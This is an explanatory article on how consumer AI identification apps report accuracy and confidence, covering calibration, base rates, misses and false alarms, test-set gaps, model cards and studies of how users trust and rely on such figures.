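# Telling users of consumer AI apps how accurate the model is: accuracy figures, confidence displays and overtrust

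## What is the difference between an app's accuracy and its confidence?

Many phone apps identify something the user has photographed or pasted in, such as a bird, a mushroom, a mark on the skin or the likely author of a text. These apps run a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a set of labels. Classifiers make mistakes, and developers have two common ways to tell users how many to expect, both usually given as percentages. They can state the model's accuracy, which is the share of all its answers that are right. Or they can show a confidence score beside each answer, which is the model's estimate of how likely that particular answer is to be right.

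### What an accuracy figure counts

The developers of an app that identifies mushrooms from photos start with a large collection of photos that experts have labelled by species. They train a classifier on most of them, adjusting it so that its labels match the experts' as often as possible. For a new photo, the classifier computes a score for every species on its list, and the app displays the species with the highest score. If the mushroom belongs to none of the listed species, the app still gives it one of their names, unless the developers have added a way to reject it.

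Classifiers tend to do better on the photos they learned from than on new ones, so developers keep some photos, called the test set, out of training and measure accuracy on those. *Mushroom image recognition and distance generation* (2022) used 9,528 photos of 12 species, with 80% for training, 10% for checking the model along the way and 10% for the test set. The model named 83.9% of the test photos correctly, which works out to about 800 right and 150 wrong.

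In *FungiTastic*, Picek, Janoušková and colleagues (2024) set a harder test, with 2,829 species from the Atlas of Danish Fungi, a database of sightings that experts label. They trained models on sightings up to the end of 2021 and tested them on sightings from 2023. This is closer to how people use an app, since they photograph mushrooms that grew after training ended. The best of the eight models gave the right species for 70.2% of the test set and ranked it among its top three for 83.2%, so a developer could honestly print either number on a store page.

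An accuracy figure depends on the model, the test set and the rule for counting right answers. The stated accuracy is the figure that the developer reports. The observed accuracy is the share of right answers that a particular user sees when using the app, and it can differ from the stated accuracy.

### One number per model, one number per answer

Suppose the developers of the mushroom app state its accuracy as 90% because it correctly identified the mushroom in 900 of 1,000 test photos. A user photographs a pale mushroom in bad light, and the app shows "field mushroom, 55%". The two figures are consistent because the 90% is an average over all the test photos, easy and hard, while the 55% applies only to this photo. The other species on the list, which may include the death cap, share the remaining 45%.

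Suppose 800 of the 1,000 test photos were clear, and the classifier's confidence on those was about 99% and it got 790 right. On the other 200, its confidence was 55% and it got 110 right. Its average accuracy would then be 900 in 1,000, or 90%. The user's photo of the pale mushroom is like those 200, so the name has about a 45% chance of being wrong, regardless of the accuracy figure on the store page.

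The arithmetic works only because the made-up scores match the made-up results. This match is called calibration. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example that when a model assigns a label with a confidence of 0.3, the label should be correct in 30% of those cases. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that neural networks are often poorly calibrated until developers correct their scores. Apple's design guidelines therefore advise developers not to display confidence unless they have checked that it matches the quality of the results.

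Accuracy and confidence figures can look almost identical in print. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of a guidebook for AI product designers, gives two sample messages for a plant app. One labels a single photo "Poison oak (80%)". The other describes the whole app: "This app categorizes images with 80% confidence on average". The second message gives the average of the model's own confidence estimates, although it reads like an accuracy claim. A developer could compute that average without checking any answers against an expert's. It equals the app's accuracy only if the estimates are correct on average.

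### Hits, misses and false alarms

A forager may care less about a mushroom's species than about whether it is poisonous. Accuracy counts every mistake on that question equally, but as Picek and colleagues point out, taking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one can kill, while the opposite mistake means at worst an empty basket.

Suppose the app sorts 1,000 test photos, 200 of poisonous mushrooms and 800 of edible ones, with these results:

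| | App's label: poisonous | App's label: edible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Really poisonous (200) | 140 hits | 60 misses |
| Really edible (800) | 40 false alarms | 760 correctly cleared |

Accuracy is the 140 hits plus the 760 correctly cleared, out of 1,000, or 90%. Three other measures, for which Google's machine-learning course gives the standard formulas (it states the last as its complement, the false positive rate), split that figure up:

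- Recall is the share of real cases that the classifier catches: 140 of 200, or 70%. Doctors call it sensitivity.
- Precision is the share of the classifier's positive answers that are right: 140 of 180, or about 78%. In medicine this is the positive predictive value. It depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common poisonous mushrooms are among the photos that users submit.
- Specificity is the share of harmless cases that the classifier correctly clears: 760 of 800, or 95%.

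Developers can trade precision against recall by moving the threshold, the score at which the app labels a mushroom poisonous. Suppose they lower it, so that the app catches 190 of the 200 poisonous mushrooms and raises 90 false alarms. Recall rises from 70% to 95%, precision drops to about 68%, and the number of poisonous mushrooms labelled edible falls from 60 to 10. Anyone planning to eat the mushrooms would want this version despite its extra false alarms, but the accuracy figure doesn't distinguish it from the first, because both are exactly 90% accurate. Google's course recommends using accuracy only alongside other measures, and favouring recall where misses do more harm than false alarms.

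### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

Developers who publish such figures may want to change what users think of the app, or what users do with its answers. Researchers call the first trust and the second reliance. Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that later work still builds on, defined trust as an attitude: the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Trust affects reliance, but so do workload, lack of time, the effort of using the system and people's confidence in their own judgment. A forager who thinks highly of the app may still not use it, and one who doubts it may follow it anyway because they have no field guide with them.

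Researchers measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by watching people's choices, but some have used the word "trust" for both. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) contrasts two experiments on explaining an AI's output to users. In one, on spotting fake hotel reviews, trust meant the percentage of cases in which people followed the machine, and it rose. In the other, on university admissions, trust was measured with a survey scale and did not change. The results seem to conflict, but the experiments measured different things.

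A survey showing that users trust an app is weak evidence about what they do with its answers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a questionnaire about trust and their intention to rely on the AI followed its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = .425). The questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Scharowski and colleagues also cite an older experiment in which participants rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

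Overtrust is trusting a system more than its reliability warrants. Lee and See use "distrust" for the opposite. Over-reliance is following the app when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Some papers call over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse", terms from older work on automation. Appropriate reliance means following right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

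A family of three in Wuhan was poisoned after relying too much on AI to check mushrooms they had picked, according to 人民日报健康客户端's *一家三口AI识菇中毒，4岁女童进PICU* (2026), a report from the *People's Daily* health service. The parents, who said they had years of experience, photographed the mushrooms to make sure they were safe. The AI gave no poison warning, and a child ended up in intensive care. Yang (2026), in *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning*, reported that French specialists who track poisonings suspect AI identification has contributed to a wider jump in cases, but this has not been confirmed.

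The Wuhan case is also a little awkward for the definitions. The parents may already have thought the mushrooms edible, in which case the AI agreed with them and failed to stop them. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, deal with this by counting only disagreements. They define a person's reliance level as a conditional probability:

reliance level = Pr(final choice = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ the person's own answer)

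To measure it, experimenters have to know what people thought before they saw the AI's answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found that 20 of the 22 studies it reviewed asked participants to decide once alone and again after seeing the AI's advice.

Guo and colleagues also object that the usual definition judges each decision by its outcome. Someone who follows an answer with a 99% chance of being right counts as over-relying if it turns out to be wrong, which seems harsh. Guo and colleagues instead compare how often a person follows the AI with how often a perfectly rational person would, given the same information. Their definition is better in principle but harder to apply, and the outcome-based count remains common. Raees and Papangelis found an over-reliance measure of that kind in 13 of their 22 studies.

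### Why more trust is not the goal

The mushroom app described earlier names 900 of 1,000 mushrooms correctly, so a user who follows every answer over-relies 100 times, while one who ignores every answer under-relies 900 times. Making users trust all its answers more reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance, because they accept more wrong answers along with the right ones.

A user who follows the 800 answers at 99% confidence and sets aside the 200 at 55% follows only 10 wrong answers but sets aside 110 right ones. Counting both as errors, this is slightly worse than following everything, 120 errors against 100. For mushrooms it is obviously better, because most of the 120 are edible mushrooms left in the wood or names to look up in a field guide. For an app that names garden birds, the error count might be the fairer test. The appropriate amount of caution depends on how much harm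 a wrong answer does.

Lee and See use the word "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An accuracy figure can do little to improve resolution because it is the same for every photo. It can correct a mistaken belief about how often the app is right overall, and Guo and colleagues suggest using it for that purpose. To tell good answers from bad ones, users need information about each particular answer, which a confidence score is meant to provide.

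### Where an app can report its performance

Developers have four main places to put these numbers, and the places suit different ones.

- The store listing or product page reaches people before they install or buy. Microsoft's *SimCam* example shows a home security camera whose makers reported its performance there. Microsoft approved, while recommending more detailed figures for specific groups or conditions.
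- The first-use screens can explain what the model is good and bad at. Google PAIR's plant app might disclose that 75% of its training examples were plants native to North America and 25% came from South America. It might also explain that the developers favoured recall over precision, so that it may flag some harmless plants as unsafe.
- The result screen is the natural home of a confidence score, because the score belongs to one answer. Microsoft's *Kayak* example is a travel site that shows its confidence in a specific price forecast. A percentage isn't the only option: Apple suggests categories such as "high chance" and "low chance", and its Photos app asks users to confirm a face when confidence is lower.
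- The help page has room for the test set, the counting rule and separate results for different conditions. It works only if users can find it.

Microsoft's *Pattern 2C* (2021), part of a toolkit for designers of AI products, lists the usual problems with reporting a system's performance to users: they can't find the information, it covers only overall performance, or it has no clear bearing on what they should do. Microsoft also warns designers against using a general performance figure in place of alerts that the system is likely to perform badly.

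## Why can a correct accuracy figure still mislead?

Developers can calculate an accuracy figure correctly and still mislead users, because the figure is an average over test photos. A user usually wants to know something narrower, such as whether a warning about one mark on their arm is likely to be true.

### Warnings about rare conditions

Suppose people submit 1,000 photos to an app that checks skin marks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and 20 of the photos show one. The app catches 18 of the 20 melanomas (90% recall) and clears 882 of the 980 harmless marks (90% specificity). It is right about 900 of the 1,000 photos, so the developer can state an accuracy of 90%.

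The other 98 harmless marks set off false alarms. With the 18 hits, that makes 116 warnings, of which 18, or 15.5%, are right. A user who sees a warning and remembers "90% accurate" could easily overestimate the chance of melanoma about sixfold. The warning is still useful, because it raises that chance from 2% to 15.5%, which is enough to justify seeing a doctor. An all-clear lowers it to 2 in 884, or about 0.2%.

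An app that answered "harmless" to every photo would be 98% accurate on the same 1,000 photos but miss every harmful case. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) makes the same point about lung nodules. A classifier that always answers "benign" is right about half the time on a balanced training set, but 99% of the time in a population where 1 nodule in 100 is malignant.

The chance that a warning is right is the app's precision, and it follows from three numbers:

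precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

With recall and specificity fixed at 90%, only the base rate changes the result:

| Share of photos showing melanoma | App's accuracy | Chance that a warning is right | Accuracy of always answering "harmless" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 20% | 90% | 69% | 80% |
| 2% | 90% | 15.5% | 98% |
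| 0.2% | 90% | 1.8% | 99.8% |

Test sets tend to have base rates near the top of this table, while users' base rates are near the bottom. Researchers often keep every example of a rare condition and drop many of the common ones, and *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) warns that precision measured on such a set is too optimistic. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* (Shah and Agarwal, 2026) tested popular skin apps on 51 malignant and 51 benign marks. That is a sensible way to measure recall and specificity, which *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) explains don't depend on the base rate. But precision measured on a half-malignant set would be of very little use to someone at home. Thresholds have a similar problem. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under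 Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found that decision rules tuned at one base rate did not carry over to another.

*Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults* (Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues, 2020) does this calculation for SkinVision, the app with the best results in the review. It applies one study's sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 79% to a hypothetical group of 1,000 adults, 30 of whom have a melanoma. The app would miss four melanomas and raise more than 200 false alarms, so only about one warning in nine would be right.

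The base rate also varies between users of the same product. The Apple Watch can alert its wearer to possible high blood pressure, using a deep-learning model applied to optical heart sensor readings. Apple's validation study (2025) found a sensitivity of 41.2% and a specificity of 92.3%. Researchers combined these error rates with survey data on how many American adults have high blood pressure without knowing it. According to University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch's Ability* (2026), someone under 30 who gets an alert has a 47% chance of having high blood pressure, compared with 81% for someone aged 60 or over. Among people who get no alert, the chance is 10% for the younger group and 34% for the older one. These percentages match what the formula gives if the watch performs equally well at every age. Apple found lower sensitivity and higher specificity in people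 under 60, so the real gap may be somewhat different.

### Easy classes and hard ones

A mushroom app can have a similar problem even if it never issues a warning. Suppose it correctly names 97% of the 900 photos of common species in its test set and 40% of the 100 photos of poisonous lookalikes. It gets 873 + 40 = 913 of the 1,000 photos right, an accuracy of 91.3%. But for a forager whose finds are half common species and half lookalikes, its accuracy is 68.5%, the midpoint between 97% and 40%.

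The forager's mix is plausible because people don't need an app for the mushrooms they already know, so they may photograph mainly the doubtful ones. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of lookalikes among the finds lowers accuracy by 5.7 points. A developer could publish the plain average of the two class results, which is also 68.5%, but that figure would be too low for someone who photographs everything on a walk. Neither average shows the 40% accuracy on lookalikes, which matters most to anyone who plans to eat the mushrooms.

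*Efficacy of an Artificial Intelligence App (Aysa) in Dermatological Diagnosis* (Marri, Albadri and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of a consumer skin app on 700 patients at a clinic in India. The app's first answer was right for 71% of patients overall, but for only 2 of the 20 with malignant tumours. The reported accuracy for malignant tumours was still 97.3%, because it also counts the 679 patients who didn't have one and whom the app correctly placed in other categories. An app that never diagnosed a malignant tumour would have scored 97.1% (680 out of 700).

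The score of two out of 20 also needs careful reading, because an answer counted as correct only if the app named the exact disease. The app labelled about three quarters of the basal cell carcinomas, a common and less aggressive skin cancer, as melanoma. That diagnosis is wrong, but it would still send a worried user to a doctor.

Recall and specificity are averages too. Apple's watch flagged 53.7% of people with the more severe stage of high blood pressure but 29.6% of those with the milder stage. It correctly gave no alert to 95.3% of people with normal readings, but to only 82.8% of those whose readings were raised but below the cut-off. Neither measure depends on how common the condition is, but both depend on how severe the cases are and how closely the healthy people resemble the ill ones.

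### Photos that the test left out

Skin Image Search is an online service that takes smartphone photos of a skin problem and lists five possible diagnoses. Its company reported that the right diagnosis came first for 31.6% of photos and was among the five for 69.9%. *Using artificial intelligence on dermatology conditions in Uganda* (Kamulegeya, Bwanika and colleagues, 2023) tested the service on 123 photos sent in by users of a Ugandan telehealth service, all showing very dark skin. The right diagnosis came first for 8.9% of these photos and was among the five for 17%.

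The researchers attributed this to the training data, of which an estimated 5–10% showed black skin. That probably explains much of it, but the mix of diseases differed too. More than a quarter of the Ugandan photos showed fungal infections, and the app identified none of them. Even among the other 90 photos, it listed the right diagnosis for only 21, or 23%. General practitioners made the reference diagnoses, so a few of the app's apparent mistakes may be theirs. On the other hand, the researchers had dropped 50 of the original 173 photos for reasons such as blur, bad light or a bandage in the way, and ordinary users send plenty of photos like that.

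Studies often leave out bad photos. Freeman and colleagues reviewed nine studies of skin cancer apps. In seven, researchers used the app to photograph the marks, sometimes trying up to ten times for each one. In one study, researchers tried to photograph 199 marks, and the app could not assess 90 of them. If the app had assessed 80% of the other 109 correctly, the study would have reported 80% accuracy, even though the app would have correctly assessed only 87 of the 199 marks, or 44%.

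Another study in the review took at least three photos of each mark and excluded any mark that the app rated high-risk in one photo and low-risk in another. A user who takes one photo of such a mark gets only one of these ratings, with no hint that a second photo might produce the other.

The range of skin conditions in a test matters as much as the quality of the photos. The original SkinVision app caught 73% of melanomas in a study of pigmented marks. A later study included unpigmented marks and also counted other skin cancers and precancerous growths as targets, and the app caught 26% of those targets. The US Federal Trade Commission challenged a 98% accuracy claim for an AI text detector that involved a similar mismatch between test and use.

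For some inputs, the right answer is not among those an app can give. Marri and colleagues excluded hair, nail and blistering disorders from their test because the app is not designed to recognise them. That is fair to the app, but someone with a blistering rash can still photograph it and get eight wrong suggestions. Suppose a mushroom app is 90% accurate for the species on its list, and a fifth of a forager's finds are not on it. The app will then identify at most 72% of the finds correctly. The 12-species mushroom model described earlier would do far worse in a Danish wood, where recorders have logged thousands of species.

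### A right answer somewhere in the top five

The 69.9% that Skin Image Search's company reported is more than double the app's 31.6% only because of the counting rule. Under top-five counting, an answer is right if the true label appears anywhere among the app's five best guesses. Developers and researchers also use shorter and longer lists. Aysa shows eight possible diagnoses, and its score rises from 71% for the first one to 86.1% for the first three and 95.1% for all eight. In *Analyzing the Predictability of an Artificial Intelligence App (Tibot)*, a test of another skin app on 600 patients, the figures were 80.6% for the exact diagnosis and 96.1% for the top three.

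A top-five accuracy figure is reasonable for an app that displays all five answers and helps people compare them. A birdwatcher with five pictures and the bird still in view can often pick the right one. A person with a rash usually can't tell which answer is right, and if the list includes both a harmless condition and a serious one, they still don't know whether to see a doctor. An app that displays only its first answer should not advertise a top-five figure.

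A longer list is also more likely to include the right disease by chance. Skin Image Search recognised 33 diseases, so five picked at random would include the right one about 15% of the time, provided it was one of the 33. On the Ugandan photos, the app's list included the right disease 17% of the time, barely better than chance. Its first answer was right 8.9% of the time, compared with 3% by chance.

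An accuracy figure also depends on the standard used to judge the app's answers. *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App* tested SkinVision on 1,204 pigmented marks and found a sensitivity of 41.3% to 83.3%, depending on whether the researchers compared the app with laboratory analysis of tissue or with a combination of dermatologists' and other systems' risk ratings. A developer could quote either end of that range without misreporting any of the app's answers.

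### "Up to" figures and small tests

Aysa recognised 97% of vitiligo cases, in which patches of skin lose their colour. An advertisement for "up to 97% accuracy" would therefore be true, even though Aysa's first answer was right for 71% of patients. "Up to" lets a developer quote the result for the best class, lighting or phone without telling users how accurate the app is in other cases.

The best category may also have come out on top by luck. If an app is 80% accurate in each of 12 categories and the developer tests it on 20 photos per category, the chance that it gets at least 19 right is about 7% in a given category, but about 58% in at least one of the 12. So more often than not, the developer could print "up to 95%" for an app that is 80% accurate in every category.

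Small tests are unreliable even when nobody picks the best result. Say that an app gets 45 out of 50 photos right. A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. The usual approximation, with p for the measured accuracy and n for the number of photos, is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n) = 0.90 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 50) = 0.90 ± 0.083

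The app's true accuracy could plausibly be from about 82% to 98%. If it had scored the same 90% on 5,000 photos, the range would shrink to 89.2–90.8%.

For recall, n is the number of real cases, which can be tiny even in a large test. Marri and colleagues had 700 patients, so the interval around the 97.3% accuracy for malignant tumours runs only from 95.8% to 98.4%. The recall for those tumours is based on just 20 people, and its interval runs from 1.2% to 31.7%. The approximation above works badly for numbers this small, so statisticians use exact methods instead. One study in Freeman and colleagues' review included 15 marks, five of them melanomas. An app that catches one of five has a measured recall of 20%, with an exact interval from about 0.5% to 72%.

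A confidence interval accounts only for chance in which photos ended up in the test. It doesn't account for blurred photos or missing species, so a narrow interval can make a test on the wrong photos seem more reliable than it is.

### What a figure needs beside it

To apply an accuracy figure to their own photos, users need to know four other things.

- **The test population:** where the photos came from, who took them, how many there were, how common the condition was and which photos the testers threw out.
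- **The type of error:** misses and false alarms as separate numbers, and whether the right answer had to come first or merely appear on a list.
- **Results by class:** above all for the classes where a mistake does harm, with an interval if there were few cases.
- **The date:** and with it the version of the app. Freeman and colleagues note that apps keep changing, and that the studies they reviewed did not say which version of the algorithm they had tested.

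The date of an accuracy figure matters because an update can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. A revision of SkinVision raised its recall on the mixed set of pigmented and unpigmented marks from 26% to 71%, while specificity fell from 75% to 56%. Someone relying on the older figures would have expected more misses and fewer false alarms than the revised app produced.

Apple's paper on its blood pressure alerts comes close to meeting all four requirements. It is dated September 2025, reports sensitivity and specificity separately with intervals for both, breaks results down by severity, and compares groups by age, sex, race, skin tone and body mass. It also reports that 1,863 of the 2,229 people enrolled supplied usable data. During set-up, the watch displays a message that not everyone with high blood pressure will get an alert. However, a separate team had to work out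 what an alert means for a person of a given age.

### Model cards, and who reads them

Publishing these details in a standard form goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which proposed that developers release every trained model with a one- or two-page "model card". The card has nine sections: model details, including version and date; intended use; factors that may affect performance, such as lighting or skin type; metrics; test data; training data; results; ethical considerations; and caveats.

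Results should include confidence intervals and be reported separately for each relevant group, including combinations such as age and sex. The section on intended use also lists uses to avoid, an idea taken from warning labels on food and toys. One suggested warning is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (tokens are the words or pieces of words that a model processes).

Mitchell and colleagues wrote two sample cards. One shows that when a smile detector labelled a face as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. An overall accuracy figure would have hidden this. The other card compares the first version of a toxic-comment detector, which did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", with the much improved fifth version. This change between versions is a reason to update the card at each release.

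"Model Cards for Model Reporting" expresses the hope that people affected by a model will read its card, as well as developers and policymakers. It also acknowledges that a card's reliability depends on the honesty of whoever writes it, and leaves it to future research to study how different readers interpret cards.

Later work suggests that model cards mostly serve other developers. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) notes that their readers are often developers. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 18 popular cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found material that helps practitioners try a model, trace it to related work and cite it. The cards averaged 1,129 words, and 12 of the 18 had sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse.

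How complete the cards are depends on the sample. According to *MetaGAI* (2026), a 2024 analysis of many cards found that sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) looked at only 100 cards and found that over 90% included evaluation metrics, but roughly 60% listed uses to avoid.

Evidence on lay readers is thin. The best is from *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), which compared a short card on an AI system's risks and benefits with a longer report. Its 235 participants, including 105 members of the public, found the card easier to digest. One member of the public called it "less intimidating", though some participants thought it too simple for complex decisions. But the participants had agreed to take part in a study and had the card in front of them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) goes further in adapting the format to different readers,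 showing a plain-language summary by default and technical details on request. Interviewees were mostly positive, but interviews about a prototype don't show how many app users would open such a page on their own, or whether it would change what they do with the app's next answer.

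## What do lay users make of a stated accuracy figure?

Users who would never open a model card may still see a single accuracy figure, such as "85% accurate", on an app's store page. Whether 85% seems good enough to them depends on what the app does with its answers and which mistakes they have to deal with.

### Good enough for what?

*How Good is 85%?* (Kay, Patel and Kientz, 2015) presents a survey designed to help developers find out how accurate a classifier must be before people will accept it. The survey describes an app and then 16 versions of it, one for each combination of precision and recall, with each set at 50%, 66%, 83% or 100%. It gives the results as counts, because earlier research suggested that people reason better with counts than with percentages.

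One version of a scenario about a home electricity monitor is roughly as follows. You used your clothes dryer 10 times in three months. The monitor recorded 8 of those uses and mistook the other 2 for a different appliance. It also recorded the dryer twice when you were running something else. People then rate how acceptable they find this accuracy, how useful the monitor would be and how likely they would be to start using it.

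Two of the four imaginary apps were burglar alarms built on the same classifier, which recognises the members of a household and reacts when a stranger enters alone. One alarm sends the owner a text message. The other calls the police. From the ratings, Kay and colleagues estimated how much weight people gave to precision (few false alarms) relative to recall (few missed intruders). The formula that best matched the ratings was a weighted average of this form:

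score = precision^α × recall^(1 − α)

If α is 0.5, precision and recall count equally, and a lower α favours recall. Among the 24 people assigned to compare the two alarms, α was 0.42 for the alarm that sent a text message and 0.53 for the one that called the police. They would accept more false alarms to catch more intruders when a false alarm only meant a text message.

Suppose 12 strangers enter a house and family members come home 2,000 times. Alarm A detects all 12 strangers but raises 6 false alarms, while alarm B detects 8 and raises none. If the alarms send text messages, A scores higher, 0.84 against 0.79. If they call the police, B scores slightly higher, 0.83 against 0.81. An accuracy figure would be useless for choosing between them, because it counts every time an alarm correctly stays silent, which makes both more than 99% accurate. Kay and colleagues left those cases out of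 their analysis, since it isn't clear that they mean anything to users.

The survey had only 50 participants, and 14 of them didn't finish it. The 26 people outside the alarm comparison also rated the text-message alarm, along with the electricity monitor and an app for finding colleagues at work. Their α for the text-message alarm was 0.30, compared with 0.42 in the comparison group. That gap is about as large as the one between the text-message alarm's 0.42 and the police alarm's 0.53. The direction of the difference between the two alarms is believable, but another 50 people could easily produce other weights.

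A second weakness of imaginary apps is that people have no experience of their accuracy. Kay and colleagues examined this with weather apps, whose users find out every day whether the forecast was right. In a follow-up, 22 people rated the rain forecasts of the apps they already used, then rated imaginary versions of one of those apps with given numbers of hits, misses and false alarms. The researchers also had a year of the forecasters' real results for Seattle.

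People rated real apps more favourably than imaginary ones of the same accuracy, and differences in accuracy affected their ratings less. The correlation between acceptable accuracy and usefulness was 0.98 for the imaginary apps but only 0.37 for the real ones, presumably because a real app can also be quick or pleasant to use. Using ratings of the imaginary apps to predict those of the real ones gave an error of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, only slightly better than the 1.09 from guessing the middle rating every time. These results are imprecise because the study had only 22 participants, all in one city, but they suggest that people care more about an accuracy figure when they have nothing else to judge an app by.

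### How accurate a classifier seems

Users who have tried an app form their own impression of its accuracy, which can differ a good deal from its actual accuracy. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, showed people 30 sentences by shoppers describing either a jacket or a laptop they wanted. Each sentence was labelled "jacket" or "laptop", and participants judged whether the label was right. Some sentences were easy to classify, such as one asking for pockets and a hood. Others were effectively impossible, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one", but the researchers knew the right answer because they knew which product each shopper was describing.

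Each of the 225 participants saw the output of one of five made-up classifiers, with 45 people per classifier. Three of the classifiers labelled 22 of the 30 sentences correctly (73%) and differed only in where their eight mistakes fell. Nobody told participants which labels were correct, and at the end they estimated the number of correct labels.

| Classifier | Real accuracy | Average estimate |
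| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight mistakes, all on easy sentences | 73% | 66% |
| Eight mistakes, all on difficult sentences | 73% | 73% |
| Eight mistakes, all on impossible sentences | 73% | 78% |
| No mistakes, mixed sentences | 100% | 82% |
| No mistakes, easy sentences only | 100% | 95% |

People miss mistakes on hard items partly because they accept the classifier's label when they are unsure. Several participants wrote that they had done this. On the ten impossible sentences, one classifier got only two right, yet participants accepted 67% of its labels. Participants still seem to have had some doubts about the labels they accepted. Those who saw the faultless classifier on mixed sentences accepted 89% of its labels but guessed that only 82% were right.

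If this carries over to photos, users will underrate the mistakes that matter most. They could think better of a mushroom app that confuses the field mushroom with the death cap than of one that makes the obvious mistake of calling a bright red toadstool a field mushroom. They can't tell a field mushroom from a death cap themselves, which may be why they opened the app.

The kind of mistake a system makes also affects how accurate users think it is. Papenmeier and colleagues cite an experiment with software that found meeting requests in emails. Users thought the version tuned to avoid false alarms was less accurate than the version tuned to avoid misses.

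People who can easily judge the answers themselves don't need to be told the accuracy. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, had people sort 15 tweets into offensive and harmless, then sort them again with a classifier's labels in view. The classifier was 97%, 76% or 3% accurate, depending on the group. Among people who saw no explanations of the labels, average trust scores were 3.0, 2.6 and 2.0, respectively. Trust fell with accuracy, though arguably it should have fallen further for a classifier that was wrong about nearly every tweet.

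A single mistake can matter too. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people 14 images each, with a classifier's verdict on whether each image was dangerous. Half played military operators looking for security risks, and half played moderators protecting children on social media. The classifier either made no mistakes or raised one false alarm at the beginning, the end or a random point. An earlier group of 117 people had judged which false alarms would be serious.

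Average trust was 3.03 out of 5 in the groups assigned to serious mistakes and 3.27 in those assigned to minor ones. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor mistake came last. Both of those classifiers classified 13 of 14 images correctly, so a store page could call either 93% accurate. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

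These results are tentative. Each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people. Comparisons between individual groups showed clear differences in the military setting but not in the social media one. When Freel and colleagues excluded people who had seen no mistakes, the combined effect of severity and timing was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08). Participants rated their trust after the last image, so a late mistake was also the freshest in memory. Earlier experiments with robots had conflicting results on timing, and in one, serious mistakes did more damage at the start.

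### The same advice with a different number beside it

Trust ratings don't show whether people will follow the app's next answer. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three experiments that measured this by letting people follow or ignore a model's advice. The first had 1,994 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They predicted whether someone who had been on a speed date wanted to see the other person again. For each of 40 real dates, participants read a profile, made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and then decided whether to change their own.

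One group saw no accuracy figure. The others read that the model had been right for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of people in a large data set, and saw the figure again beside every prediction. All four figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies. They then picked 40 dates for which all four models gave the same predictions. Participants therefore received identical advice, which was right 80% of the time, and any systematic difference between the groups came from the stated accuracy.

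Participants did not find out whether any particular answer was right, but after 20 dates a results screen told them how many predictions they and the model had each got right so far. Yin and colleagues measured how often participants' final predictions agreed with the model's, and how often participants switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing with it. The second measure is the same as the "reliance level" of Guo and colleagues, described earlier. Participants also rated their trust in the model at the end.

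A higher stated accuracy increased all three. The table gives the effect sizes as η² (eta squared), the share of the variation between people that the stated accuracy accounts for.

| Measure | Before the results screen | After the results screen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeing with the model | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Switching to the model's answer | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Self-reported trust | 4.9% | 0.8% |

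The stated accuracy figure had an effect, but most of the variation came from other sources, and the effect shrank to about a quarter of its size or less once people had seen results. A figure on an app's store page would probably have less influence, because users see it once, while the experiment repeated it 40 times.

The effect also varied with the figure. Before the results screen, people who had read "90%" or "95%" followed the model more than the rest. Those who had read "60%" or "70%" behaved much like those who had seen no figure, so users who see no figure apparently don't assume the model is highly accurate. A developer with a weak model would therefore lose little and gain nothing by publishing its accuracy, which matters for markets where sellers can choose not to disclose quality.

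Paying participants for correct predictions made no detectable difference to how much they relied on the model. Half of them received 10 cents for each correct final prediction, up to $4, on top of a flat $1.50. Yin and colleagues warn that higher stakes might change this result, and deciding whether to eat a mushroom involves a very different kind of stake from a few dollars.

It is harder to say whether the extra reliance was overtrust. When a person and a model disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Suppose someone gets 12 of 20 predictions right alone and the model gets 16. The model's lead of four comes entirely from the questions where they disagree, so if they disagree on ten, the model is right on seven and the person on three. Switching to the model's answer every time would gain the person seven right answers and lose three.

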